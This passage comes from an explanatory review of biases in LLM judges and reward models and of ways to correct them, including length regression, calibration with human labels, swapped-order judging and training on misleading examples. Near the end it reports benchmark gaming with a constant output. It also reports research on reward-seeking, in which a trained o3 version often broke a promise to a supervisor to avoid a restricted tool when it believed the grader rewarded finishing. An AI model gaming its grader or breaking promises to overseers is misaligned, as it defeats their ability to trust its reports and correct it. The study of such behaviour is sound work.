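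The results for rankings are less consistent. When eight reward models ranked the models on AlpacaEval, the correction moved six of the rankings closer to the August 2024 Arena ranking and two further away. In the worst case, the correlation fell from 0.868 to 0.822. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the correlation rose only from 0.944 to 0.947, while with length control it was 0.953.

A likely reason for the mixed results is the assumption that true quality is, on average, the same at every length. Xu and colleagues' correction relies on essentially this assumption, so it removes real quality from the scores if longer answers are better. Huang and colleagues let the user subtract only part of the estimated bonus, but the user can't tell from the scores alone how much to subtract.

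They also used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for Llama 3 8B. With one of the reward models, the trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 51.4%, compared with 41.8% with the uncorrected scores, and its answers were 22% shorter. Its average on eight other benchmarks, including mathematics and general knowledge, was 61.9, compared with 60.5. Those benchmarks are better evidence that the correction helped, because they don't use AlpacaEval's judge. But the average was still below the model's 62.7 before this training.

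### Recalibrating probabilities with human labels

CaLLM, introduced in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), uses human choices to correct the probability a judge gives for each pair. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people choose the first answer. It can be calibrated overall but not within groups of pairs. For example, the judge might give the first answer a 70% chance whether that answer is longer or shorter, while people choose it 60% of the time in one group and 80% in the other.

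Multicalibration requires the probabilities to match human choices in many groups at once, at every level of confidence. The remaining bias in a group $g$ is the largest gap in any confidence band $I$, such as 60% to 70%:

$$\text{bias}_g = \max_I \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[Y - f(X) \mid X \in g,\ f(X) \in I\right]\right|$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if people choose the first answer and 0 otherwise, and $f(X)$ is the judge's probability for that answer. CaLLM reduces these gaps in four steps:

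1. The judge gives a probability for each pair, in one order only.
2. A language model, which can be the judge itself, converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The software takes the difference between the two embeddings and compresses it.
3. Using human-labeled pairs, a program called MCGrad searches these numbers for groups in which the probabilities are consistently too high or too low, and adjusts them.
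4. The software applies the same adjustments to new pairs.

The program can correct biases without a list of them in advance, although a list helps. Adding inputs for which answer was longer, which came first and which came from the judge's own model family reduced the remaining length error by another 32% on average.

CaLLM was tested on five preference datasets with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. The median reduction in error was 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The other methods, which included length control and asking the judge in both orders, achieved at most 36%, 22% and 31%. CaLLM also increased agreement with the labels on held-out ordinary pairs by about 4.6 percentage points on average.

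Adjusting a verdict's probability changes accuracy only when the probability crosses 50% and the verdict reverses. Suppose the adjustments reverse 10 of 100 verdicts, and each reversed verdict has a true 60% chance of being right. On average, six wrong verdicts become right and four right ones become wrong, a net gain of two. If the new probabilities are still badly calibrated, the gain can disappear.

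CaLLM's main drawback is that it needs human labels. The datasets ranged from 709 pairs to about 74,000, and the researchers used four fifths of each to fit the correction. The remaining position error was 2.8% on the largest dataset and 13.4% on the smallest. CaLLM also can't correct a bias that isn't reflected in the embeddings. Like Bridge, it defines bias relative to human choices, so if the labelers favor padded answers, the corrected judge will too.

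### Position bias and human preference in DIAL

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use human labels differently. Their method first removes each judge's position bias, then adjusts what the judges have in common to fit a small number of human comparisons:

1. For each judge, fit a Bradley–Terry model with display order as a covariate, like the white pieces in the chess example. This gives every item a score and separates out the judge's order effect.
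2. Split the judges' scores into a shared ranking and their main disagreements.
3. Fit the shared ranking to the human comparisons. If the two conflict, the method can also change the shared ranking. It chooses how much weight to give the judges by estimating how well each setting would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

We can remove the order effect without showing the judge every pair in both orders. If a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, adding the three log-odds cancels the differences in quality and leaves three times the order effect.

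Averaging the probabilities from both orders preserves the winner but shrinks its lead, so it isn't the same as removing the order effect. If A's true lead is 1 on the logistic scale and the order effect is 2, the judge prefers A 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, but without the order effect the judge would prefer A 73% of the time.

The researchers collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. When they kept 95% of the comparisons in a single order, DIAL's fit to human votes stayed stable, while a model that ignored order got much worse. On Chatbot Arena, DIAL also produced good rankings with so few human votes that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those votes alone sometimes had no finite solution. The Bradley–Terry model became reliable only at about 800 votes.

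In theory, if people's ranking follows the judges' shared ranking, 20 items need one adjustable number instead of 19, which cuts the expected error from limited human data by a factor of about 19. However, the items in these experiments were whole models, so DIAL corrects the scores behind the verdicts and predicts how two models would compare. The researchers didn't test whether it can identify the better of two particular answers.

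### Asking in both orders

The simplest change to judging is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four judges had to pick a winner each time, and the share of verdicts reversed by the swap ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

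Averaging the two verdicts removes position bias but not length bias. When the verdicts conflict, the result is a tie, and a developer still doesn't know which answer to use.

Researchers who test judges therefore often use a stricter measure. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) counts a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that is right 80% of the time in each order could score as low as 60%, if its mistakes in the two orders fall on different pairs.

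The second call may help little with some judges. *Judging the Judges* found that five judges had an average position bias of at most 0.04, while their style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76.

### Warnings, self-review and bias detectors

A developer can also use the prompt to warn the judge about a bias. For length, Yin and colleagues tell the judge not to penalize short answers or assume that longer ones are more correct. In self-review, the judge gives a verdict, checks it for signs of bias, and then reconsiders.

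A separate model, called a bias detector, can review the verdicts. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) built such detectors in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*. They edited questions to introduce four biases and recorded which edits turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A larger model explained each case, and the researchers trained small models on the 1,670 explanations that reached the right conclusion about bias. When a detector flags a verdict, the judge reads the detector's explanation and decides again, and the cycle can repeat.

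An 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges on edited questions by an average of 37.2 points for length, 9.9 for claims about majority opinion and 8.5 for emotional tone. For position, the judges became 7.2 points more consistent but hardly more accurate, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.3%.

The length test was extreme, because the correct answer to each mathematics problem was a bare number and the wrong one was a full solution averaging 139 tokens. With the detector, Llama 3.1 8B went from 20% correct to 92% on this test, but it judged both the original and the edited version correctly for only 44% of the problems. It can therefore have judged at most 52% of the originals correctly, where both answers showed their working. It has probably learned to choose the shorter answer, since it does so much better when the correct answer is a bare number.

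In October 2026, Yin and colleagues compared all three approaches on seven biases, with Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B as judges. These figures are percentages, averaged over the three judges. For position bias, they show how often the verdict stayed the same after the answers were swapped, and for the other biases, they show accuracy on edited answers.

| Bias | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-review | Trained detector |
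|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Position | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 72.9 |
| Majority opinion | 91.3 | 93.9 | 95.5 | 93.5 |
| Emotional tone | 83.8 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| Cited authority | 67.0 | 82.7 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Confident tone | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 94.0 |
| Formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 | 92.5 |

Self-review improved the result in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. The detector lowered accuracy in five of nine combinations on the last three biases, which it wasn't trained on. It also made all three judges less consistent when the answers swapped positions, even though it was trained on position bias.

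A warning worked best against fabricated citations. Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of the 500 citation questions wrong with the standard prompt. The warning corrected 62 of these verdicts and self-review only 28. In one case, Claude had chosen an answer citing a 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield that linked vaccination to autism. During self-review it recognized that the paper was fraudulent but still found no bias, because the answer matched the question about what the paper had "confirmed".

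Self-review works best when the developer knows which bias to look for. Asking Claude to look for bias in general raised its accuracy on the length test only from 94.0% to 94.8%, while naming length in the prompt raised it to 98.6%. Listing all seven biases raised it to 97.8%, and this approach is more useful in practice because developers rarely know the relevant bias in advance.

Every test except the one for position put the misleading feature on the wrong answer, so a judge that simply penalized citations would do well on the citation test. The study doesn't show how often a warning makes a judge reject a correct answer with a genuine reference. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) examined this kind of side effect. Under its strictest prompts, which instructed commercial judges to ignore citations and call equivalent answers a tie, worse answers with citations stopped winning.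 Accuracy on clear factual errors remained at 93% or higher. But when both answers reach the right conclusion and one explains it more fully, a judge under strict instructions may wrongly call a tie.

Some evidence suggests that changing how a judge works can increase its agreement with people on ordinary answers. *Judging the Judges* tested several strategies on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. The most effective raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini Flash and 4.5 for Llama. No strategy produced a significant gain for Gemini Pro or GPT-4o.

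### Training on misleading examples

If a developer can change the judge's weights, training can make it less sensitive to bias without lengthening the prompt. In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues trained judges on deliberately misleading examples. GPT-4o wrote new wrong answers to existing questions and gave each one an attractive feature, such as a confident tone or invented references. It then checked whether the original good answer was still better, and the 11.9% of examples that failed this check were removed.

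The researchers first trained the judges that write out their reasoning to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, using 100 examples for each bias. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for a badly formatted reply. They trained reward models to score the good answer above both the ordinary wrong answer and the misleading ones.

The table compares this with training on ordinary examples. The first three measures come from JudgeBiasBench. Its bias sensitivity rate is the share of correct verdicts that an edit overturns. JudgeBench is a separate test of general judging ability. All figures are percentages.

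| Judge and training | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, edited pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B judge, ordinary | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B judge, misleading examples | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B reward model, ordinary | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B reward model, misleading examples | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 58.3 |
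| Llama 3.1 8B reward model, ordinary | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model, misleading examples | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 56.6 |

Training on misleading examples cut bias sensitivity by about half to two thirds, but agreement with people on the original pairs fell by 1.0 to 2.6 points, and JudgeBench scores fell by 2.6 to 4.0 points. Both reward models improved slightly on three other general tests, while the Qwen judge did slightly worse on them.

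All three judges became more accurate on the edited pairs than on the originals. A judge that had only learned to ignore the added features should have been about equally accurate on both. The increase suggests that the judges learned to treat confident phrasing or references as signs of a wrong answer, because answers with those features were usually wrong in the training data. Another possible reason is that the edits made some of the worse answers easier to reject.

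Raising the ratio of misleading to ordinary examples from 1:4 to 1:1 didn't help. The Qwen judge's bias sensitivity rose slightly, from 10.8% to 11.9%, and its agreement with the labels on RMB, another general test, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

*One Bias After Another* warns of a similar reversal in reward models, which can come to prefer short wrong answers to correct ones after attempts to remove length bias. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid treating length as always good or always bad. They train a reward model to distinguish a user's length requirements from people's preferences about content, so it can still reward a long answer when the user asks for one.

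### Costs and access

A regression on stored verdicts, such as length control, is usually the cheapest option for a leaderboard. It works with closed models, takes no extra calls to the judge, and anyone with the data can rerun it with other covariates. The methods in this section have different requirements:

| Method | Extra work for each comparison | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Local regression | Almost none | Numerical scores for at least a few hundred answers |
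| CaLLM | Embeddings of both answers | Hundreds to thousands of human-labeled pairs |
| DIAL | Verdicts from several judges | Some human comparisons and a varied display order |
| Both orders | A second judge call | None |
| Warning | A slightly longer prompt | A description of the likely bias |
| Self-review | Up to two more judge calls | A description of the likely bias |
| Trained detector | A detector call, plus another judge call if it flags a bias | A GPU to run the detector |
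| Training the judge | None after training | Access to the weights, training data and GPUs |

Yang and colleagues' detector added 6.6 seconds and about a quarter of a cent to each comparison. For AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, that adds up to about $1.90 and, if the comparisons run one at a time, an hour and a half. Zhou and colleagues trained their judges on eight A100 GPUs, but training may still be cheaper than repeated prompting if a developer needs millions of verdicts to label training data.

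After a change to the judge or its prompt, new scores also aren't directly comparable with old ones. A leaderboard that adopted self-review would have to judge every model again, while local regression and CaLLM can use existing verdicts if those include scores or probabilities.

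## What errors survive the corrections?

A covariate regression adjusts only for measured features, and only in the form its formula assumes. That form can be wrong even for length. Suppose a judge favors answers somewhat longer than the baseline's but penalizes much longer ones. AlpacaEval's length term can only rise or only fall as length increases, so the two effects partly cancel in the fitted weight, and the correction removes little of either.

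Factual errors are a more serious gap, because no length or style correction measures them. In an example from *RM-Bench*, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. A length correction might remove the longer version's lead, but it can't distinguish between the two short sentences, which differ in length by one letter.

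Informal writing also affects verdicts, and neither length control nor Arena's style control corrects for it. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), informal or colloquial wording changed about 12% of a Llama judge's verdicts and about 2% of a GPT judge's. Newer and larger judges were generally more stable, so using one reduces the problem. An analyst could also add informality to the regression, as Polyrating does, but would first have to suspect that it matters.

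Prediction-powered inference offers broader protection, because its human labels also reflect features that nobody has thought to measure.

### Style and correctness

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, measured how much a judge penalizes false statements compared with unusual style. They took a small Llama 3 model's answers to the Arena-Hard-Auto questions, made the same kind of change to all of them, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again:

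| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The researchers introduced the factual errors by hand, for example by changing a claim that something is always true to a claim that it is never true. Sarcasm lowered the model's score about seven times as much as these errors did. Style control might restore some of the score that the compressed answers lost, but none of its covariates measures whether a statement is true.

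Four judges also rated the answers on separate criteria. Across models, the style rating correlated at 0.999 with the overall verdict, compared with 0.88 for correctness. This is weaker evidence than the edited answers provide, because the same judge gave both the style rating and the verdict, and a good overall impression may have raised the style rating. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that LLM judges often mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance.

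More recent judges can also miss changes of meaning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, had seven judges decide whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. The researchers then made small edits to the claims, and three people decided which edits made a claim say more than the evidence supported. They summarized each judge with two probabilities:

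$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{meaning unchanged})$$

$$R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{meaning changed})$$

A perfect judge would score 1 on both. These judges averaged 0.945 on $S$ and 0.319 on $R$. The share of verdicts that changed depended on the edit:

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different formatting | No | 2.9% |
| More or less formal wording | No | 5.3% |
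| Claim extended to another field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Conditions of the finding removed | Yes | 37.9% |
| Hedge such as "may" removed | Yes | 21.0% |

A judge that approved every claim would have a perfect $S$ and an $R$ of zero. Most of the bias tests described earlier measure something like $S$, so a judge can do well on them and still overlook a change of meaning. The rating scale may partly explain the low $R$, because the researchers used a cutoff to turn scores into verdicts, and a small drop in score might not change the verdict.

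Chen and colleagues also wanted to test padding, but their annotators couldn't agree on whether it changed a claim. Phrases the researchers intended as filler, such as "as is well known", sometimes added an assertion. Length control has the same difficulty separating filler from added claims.

Questions with known answers provide an independent check on correctness. When Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto's scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's, but at only 0.51 and 0.40 with those of LiveBench and HELM, two collections of benchmarks with fixed answers. The judge isn't responsible for the whole gap, because Chatbot Arena's human votes also correlated at only 0.65 and 0.68 with those collections. A developer who cares about accuracy therefore needs to measure it separately, even if the judge matches human preferences perfectly.

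### Grading questions the judge can't answer

*No Free Labels* (2025) tested whether judges can grade answers to questions they can't solve. People labeled 1,200 answers as right or wrong, on questions from MT-Bench and a new set of 160 questions about business and finance. GPT-4o's agreement with these labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on questions it had answered incorrectly. A reference answer written by a person raised agreement from 0.21 to 0.67, but a reference the judge wrote itself helped only on questions it could already solve.

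A judge that can solve most of the questions can have a high overall agreement rate even if it grades the rest poorly. The questions it can't solve are often the ones that distinguish strong models from each other.

A capable judge can also fail because it hasn't seen the material it needs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that searched for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this cautious, well-written reply found no error in three attempts. After seeing the passages, it noticed that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

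Giving judges the source documents had a large effect in a test of whether statements matched those documents. Without the source, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587, although the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. (Balanced accuracy averages the shares of faulty and error-free items that the judge classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.) With the source, the range was 0.775 to 0.795. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text.

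### Reference answers and rubrics

Reference answers still make a large difference to newer judges. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro judged plans for completing multi-step tasks, and the researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 720 of them. Its agreement was 92.2% with a reference plan and 80.8% without one. Kumar and colleagues found a similar benefit for questions with a single correct answer but none for news summaries:

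| Task | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for multi-step tasks | 80.8% | 92.2% |
| Questions with one correct answer | 64.5% | 91.9% |
| News summaries | 56.5% | 55.2% |

An article can be summarized well in many ways, so a difference from the reference summary is poor evidence of a mistake. Even when the judge also had the article, adding the reference summary removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. For open-ended tasks, the source material helps a judge more than one example of a good answer does.

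Errors are rare when the judge only has to compare a final answer with an answer key. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) checked GPT-5's verdicts against a program's on 70,431 answers to questions with whole-number solutions, and 99.31% matched. GPT-5 was too lenient on 351 of the other answers and too strict on 132. Together, these errors would raise the average score by only about 0.3 points. This task is much easier than judging an essay, because the judge is given the correct answer.

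The benefit of a reference answer depends on the judge following it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told the judges to grade by the reference anyway. For each question, the judge saw one answer that matched the new reference and one that didn't, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it often relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Reasoning also helped Qwen 3 30B, which lost 13.8 points on the science questions in its thinking version and 49.3 points in its standard version.

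Judges that follow the reference more closely grade worse when it is wrong, as several references in MT-Bench were. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), every model graded less accurately with a false solution than with no solution. The rankings of the students' answers were less affected; Gemini's correlation with the human ranking fell from 0.845 to 0.744. Developers should therefore have experts check the references, as *No Free Labels* did when it corrected the faulty ones in MT-Bench by hand.

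Detailed rubrics have a less consistent effect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models on 600 question-answer pairs. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed their accuracy. A stricter judge may catch more wrong answers but also reject more right ones. The sensitivity and specificity a developer measured with the old prompt would then be out of date.

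A panel of judges can help if its members make different mistakes. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, cites a study in which three models together agreed with expert examiners better than the best of the three did alone. When the models had the full grading materials, the gain was as large as 0.15 on a scale with a maximum of 1. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three LLM judges never beat the best single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. One reason is that different models make the same mistakes. When a cheaper decision model gave a wrong verdict on health questions, the LLM judges gave the same verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the rate expected from independent errors.

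References can also cause shared mistakes. If the reference omits a valid answer, every judge that relies on it may reject that answer, and averaging the judges' scores won't help, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out.

### Deliberate gaming

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval with a constant, uninformative output.

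Some later benchmarks include safeguards that could expose this kind of failure. *GPBam* takes the median score of judges from three developers, so fooling one judge isn't enough. It also has them grade three control answers for each case: the correct solution, the solution to a different case, and a restatement of the facts. High scores for the last two would show that the judges reward text that merely sounds legal. The protocol in *ValueBlindBench* (2026), which covers explanations of investment decisions, tests the judge for instability and manipulation and can withhold the leaderboard if the judge fails.

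These safeguards catch some untrustworthy judges, but a judge that passes them could still be fooled by a new trick. Reading a few of the highest-scoring answers is a quick extra check, and it would immediately expose a model that gives the same answer to every prompt.

### When a judge's score becomes a training target

When developers train a model to raise a judge's score, the training favors anything the judge overrates, including features the correction doesn't cover. A length correction can work as intended while the model becomes more confident, more flattering or better at hiding its mistakes.

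Kumar and colleagues show that feedback from a poorly informed judge can make answers worse. When a model revised its answers using comments from a judge that hadn't seen the user's instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Asking it to revise without any comments raised the share to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the unmet requirements raised it to 90%. The damage was almost as great in a less extreme condition, where the judge saw the request but not its specific constraints. The experiment changed only the model's answers, not its weights, so it is indirect evidence about training.

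Training can also teach a model to consider what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to measure this. It calls a model reward-seeking if the model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe directly because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

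The researchers therefore gave copies of a model conflicting beliefs:

1. They wrote realistic articles and other documents about two fictional sets of preferences. In one set, the grader rewards one way of writing a loop in code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used a particular style.

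The difference is the grader gap:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{style} \mid \text{grader rewards it}) - P(\text{style} \mid \text{grader rewards the opposite})$$

Because the other party always wants the opposite of what the grader wants, a large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On coding tasks, the gap tended to grow during training, while the models' preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

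Another test concerned honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish its task without that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
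|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of o3 looked honest when it believed the grader valued honesty, so a good score on an honesty test would have been weak evidence of how it behaved elsewhere. A model like this could also learn to satisfy an LLM judge without becoming more useful. However, the experiment didn't involve training o3 on AlpacaEval or a similar judge, and OpenAI released different versions from the ones tested.

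There is good evidence that the method detects reward-seeking. The researchers tested it on a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on its tasks, and the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. They also trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

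Detecting the problem doesn't remove it. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing models during training, since later training against bad behavior may only teach a model what the grader checks for. For benchmark scores, a developer can at least keep the training judge out of the final evaluation and use human labels or questions with known answers instead. The tuned Llama 3 model from *AlphaPO*, which did much better on AlpacaEval than on Arena-Hard, shows why a second measure is useful.

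### Errors in the human standard

Human labels can correct a judge only if the labels themselves are a reasonable standard, and experts can disagree widely on difficult work. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave the same Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The first gave almost no credit because the answer omitted the decisive section of the law, while the second accepted that the reasoning implied it. Three LLM judges gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6, close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but none of the examiners thought the answer deserved about 5 points.

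*BenGER* (2026) found similar disagreement over German legal answers. Independent reviewers' highest and lowest scores for the same answer were 23.9 raw points apart on average, while the LLM judge's average score was within 0.01 points of theirs. But the judge was less reliable on answers written by language models. Its ratings of whether an answer reached the correct legal result had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' ratings for human-written answers and 0.62 for model-written ones. A calibration set should therefore contain answers from models like those under evaluation.

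Averaging several raters reduces random differences between them, but it can hide a real dispute about what a good answer is. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) examined the usual practice of combining all the ratings of an answer into one correct label. When several ratings were defensible, this practice could select a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by other ways of collecting and combining ratings. Developers can publish the individual ratings so that others can check whether a judge differs from the average more than raters normally do.

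Raters may also be unable to check the work. Chatbot Arena voters overlooked factual errors that graduate students found with a search engine, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that judges' agreement with people varies with the raters' expertise. People with relevant training and clear criteria can provide a better standard. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three graduate annotators checked factual answers from four leading models, using the same three categories as the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. They agreed with the judge on 90% to 93% of the answers, and their labels produced the same ranking of the models as the judge's. The judge overestimated each model's rate of complete answers by 0.9 to 2.0 points, with the largest error for GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

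A judge could match many human votes without checking the content of the answers, so high agreement doesn't prove that it understands them. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict the labels in five public datasets from surface features alone, and these programs got 55% to 67% right, including 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. People may not have voted on those features, since good answers often look different from bad ones. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* points out that a judge trained on such labels will also inherit their biases.

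Attempts to balance a dataset can create a new shortcut. RewardBench's developers tried to control for length by choosing better answers that were as short as the worse ones or shorter. As a result, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs. Part of the improvement that Huang and colleagues found on RewardBench after correcting reward scores for length could therefore reflect a preference for short answers. Comparing the judge with a baseline that always picks the shorter answer on the same data would reveal this.

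Even careful votes may come from people whose prompts or preferences differ from those of a particular user. Suppose model A beats model B on 60% of coding prompts and 40% of writing prompts. If 70% of a public site's votes concern coding and the rest concern writing, A wins 54% overall. For a publisher whose prompts are 90% writing and 10% coding, A would win only 42%. Reweighting the votes by type of prompt corrects for this but assumes that the site's voters and the publisher's staff would judge the same answer alike.

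That assumption can fail badly, as the gap between experts and crowd workers on SummEval showed. A benchmark meant for editors needs at least some labels from editors.
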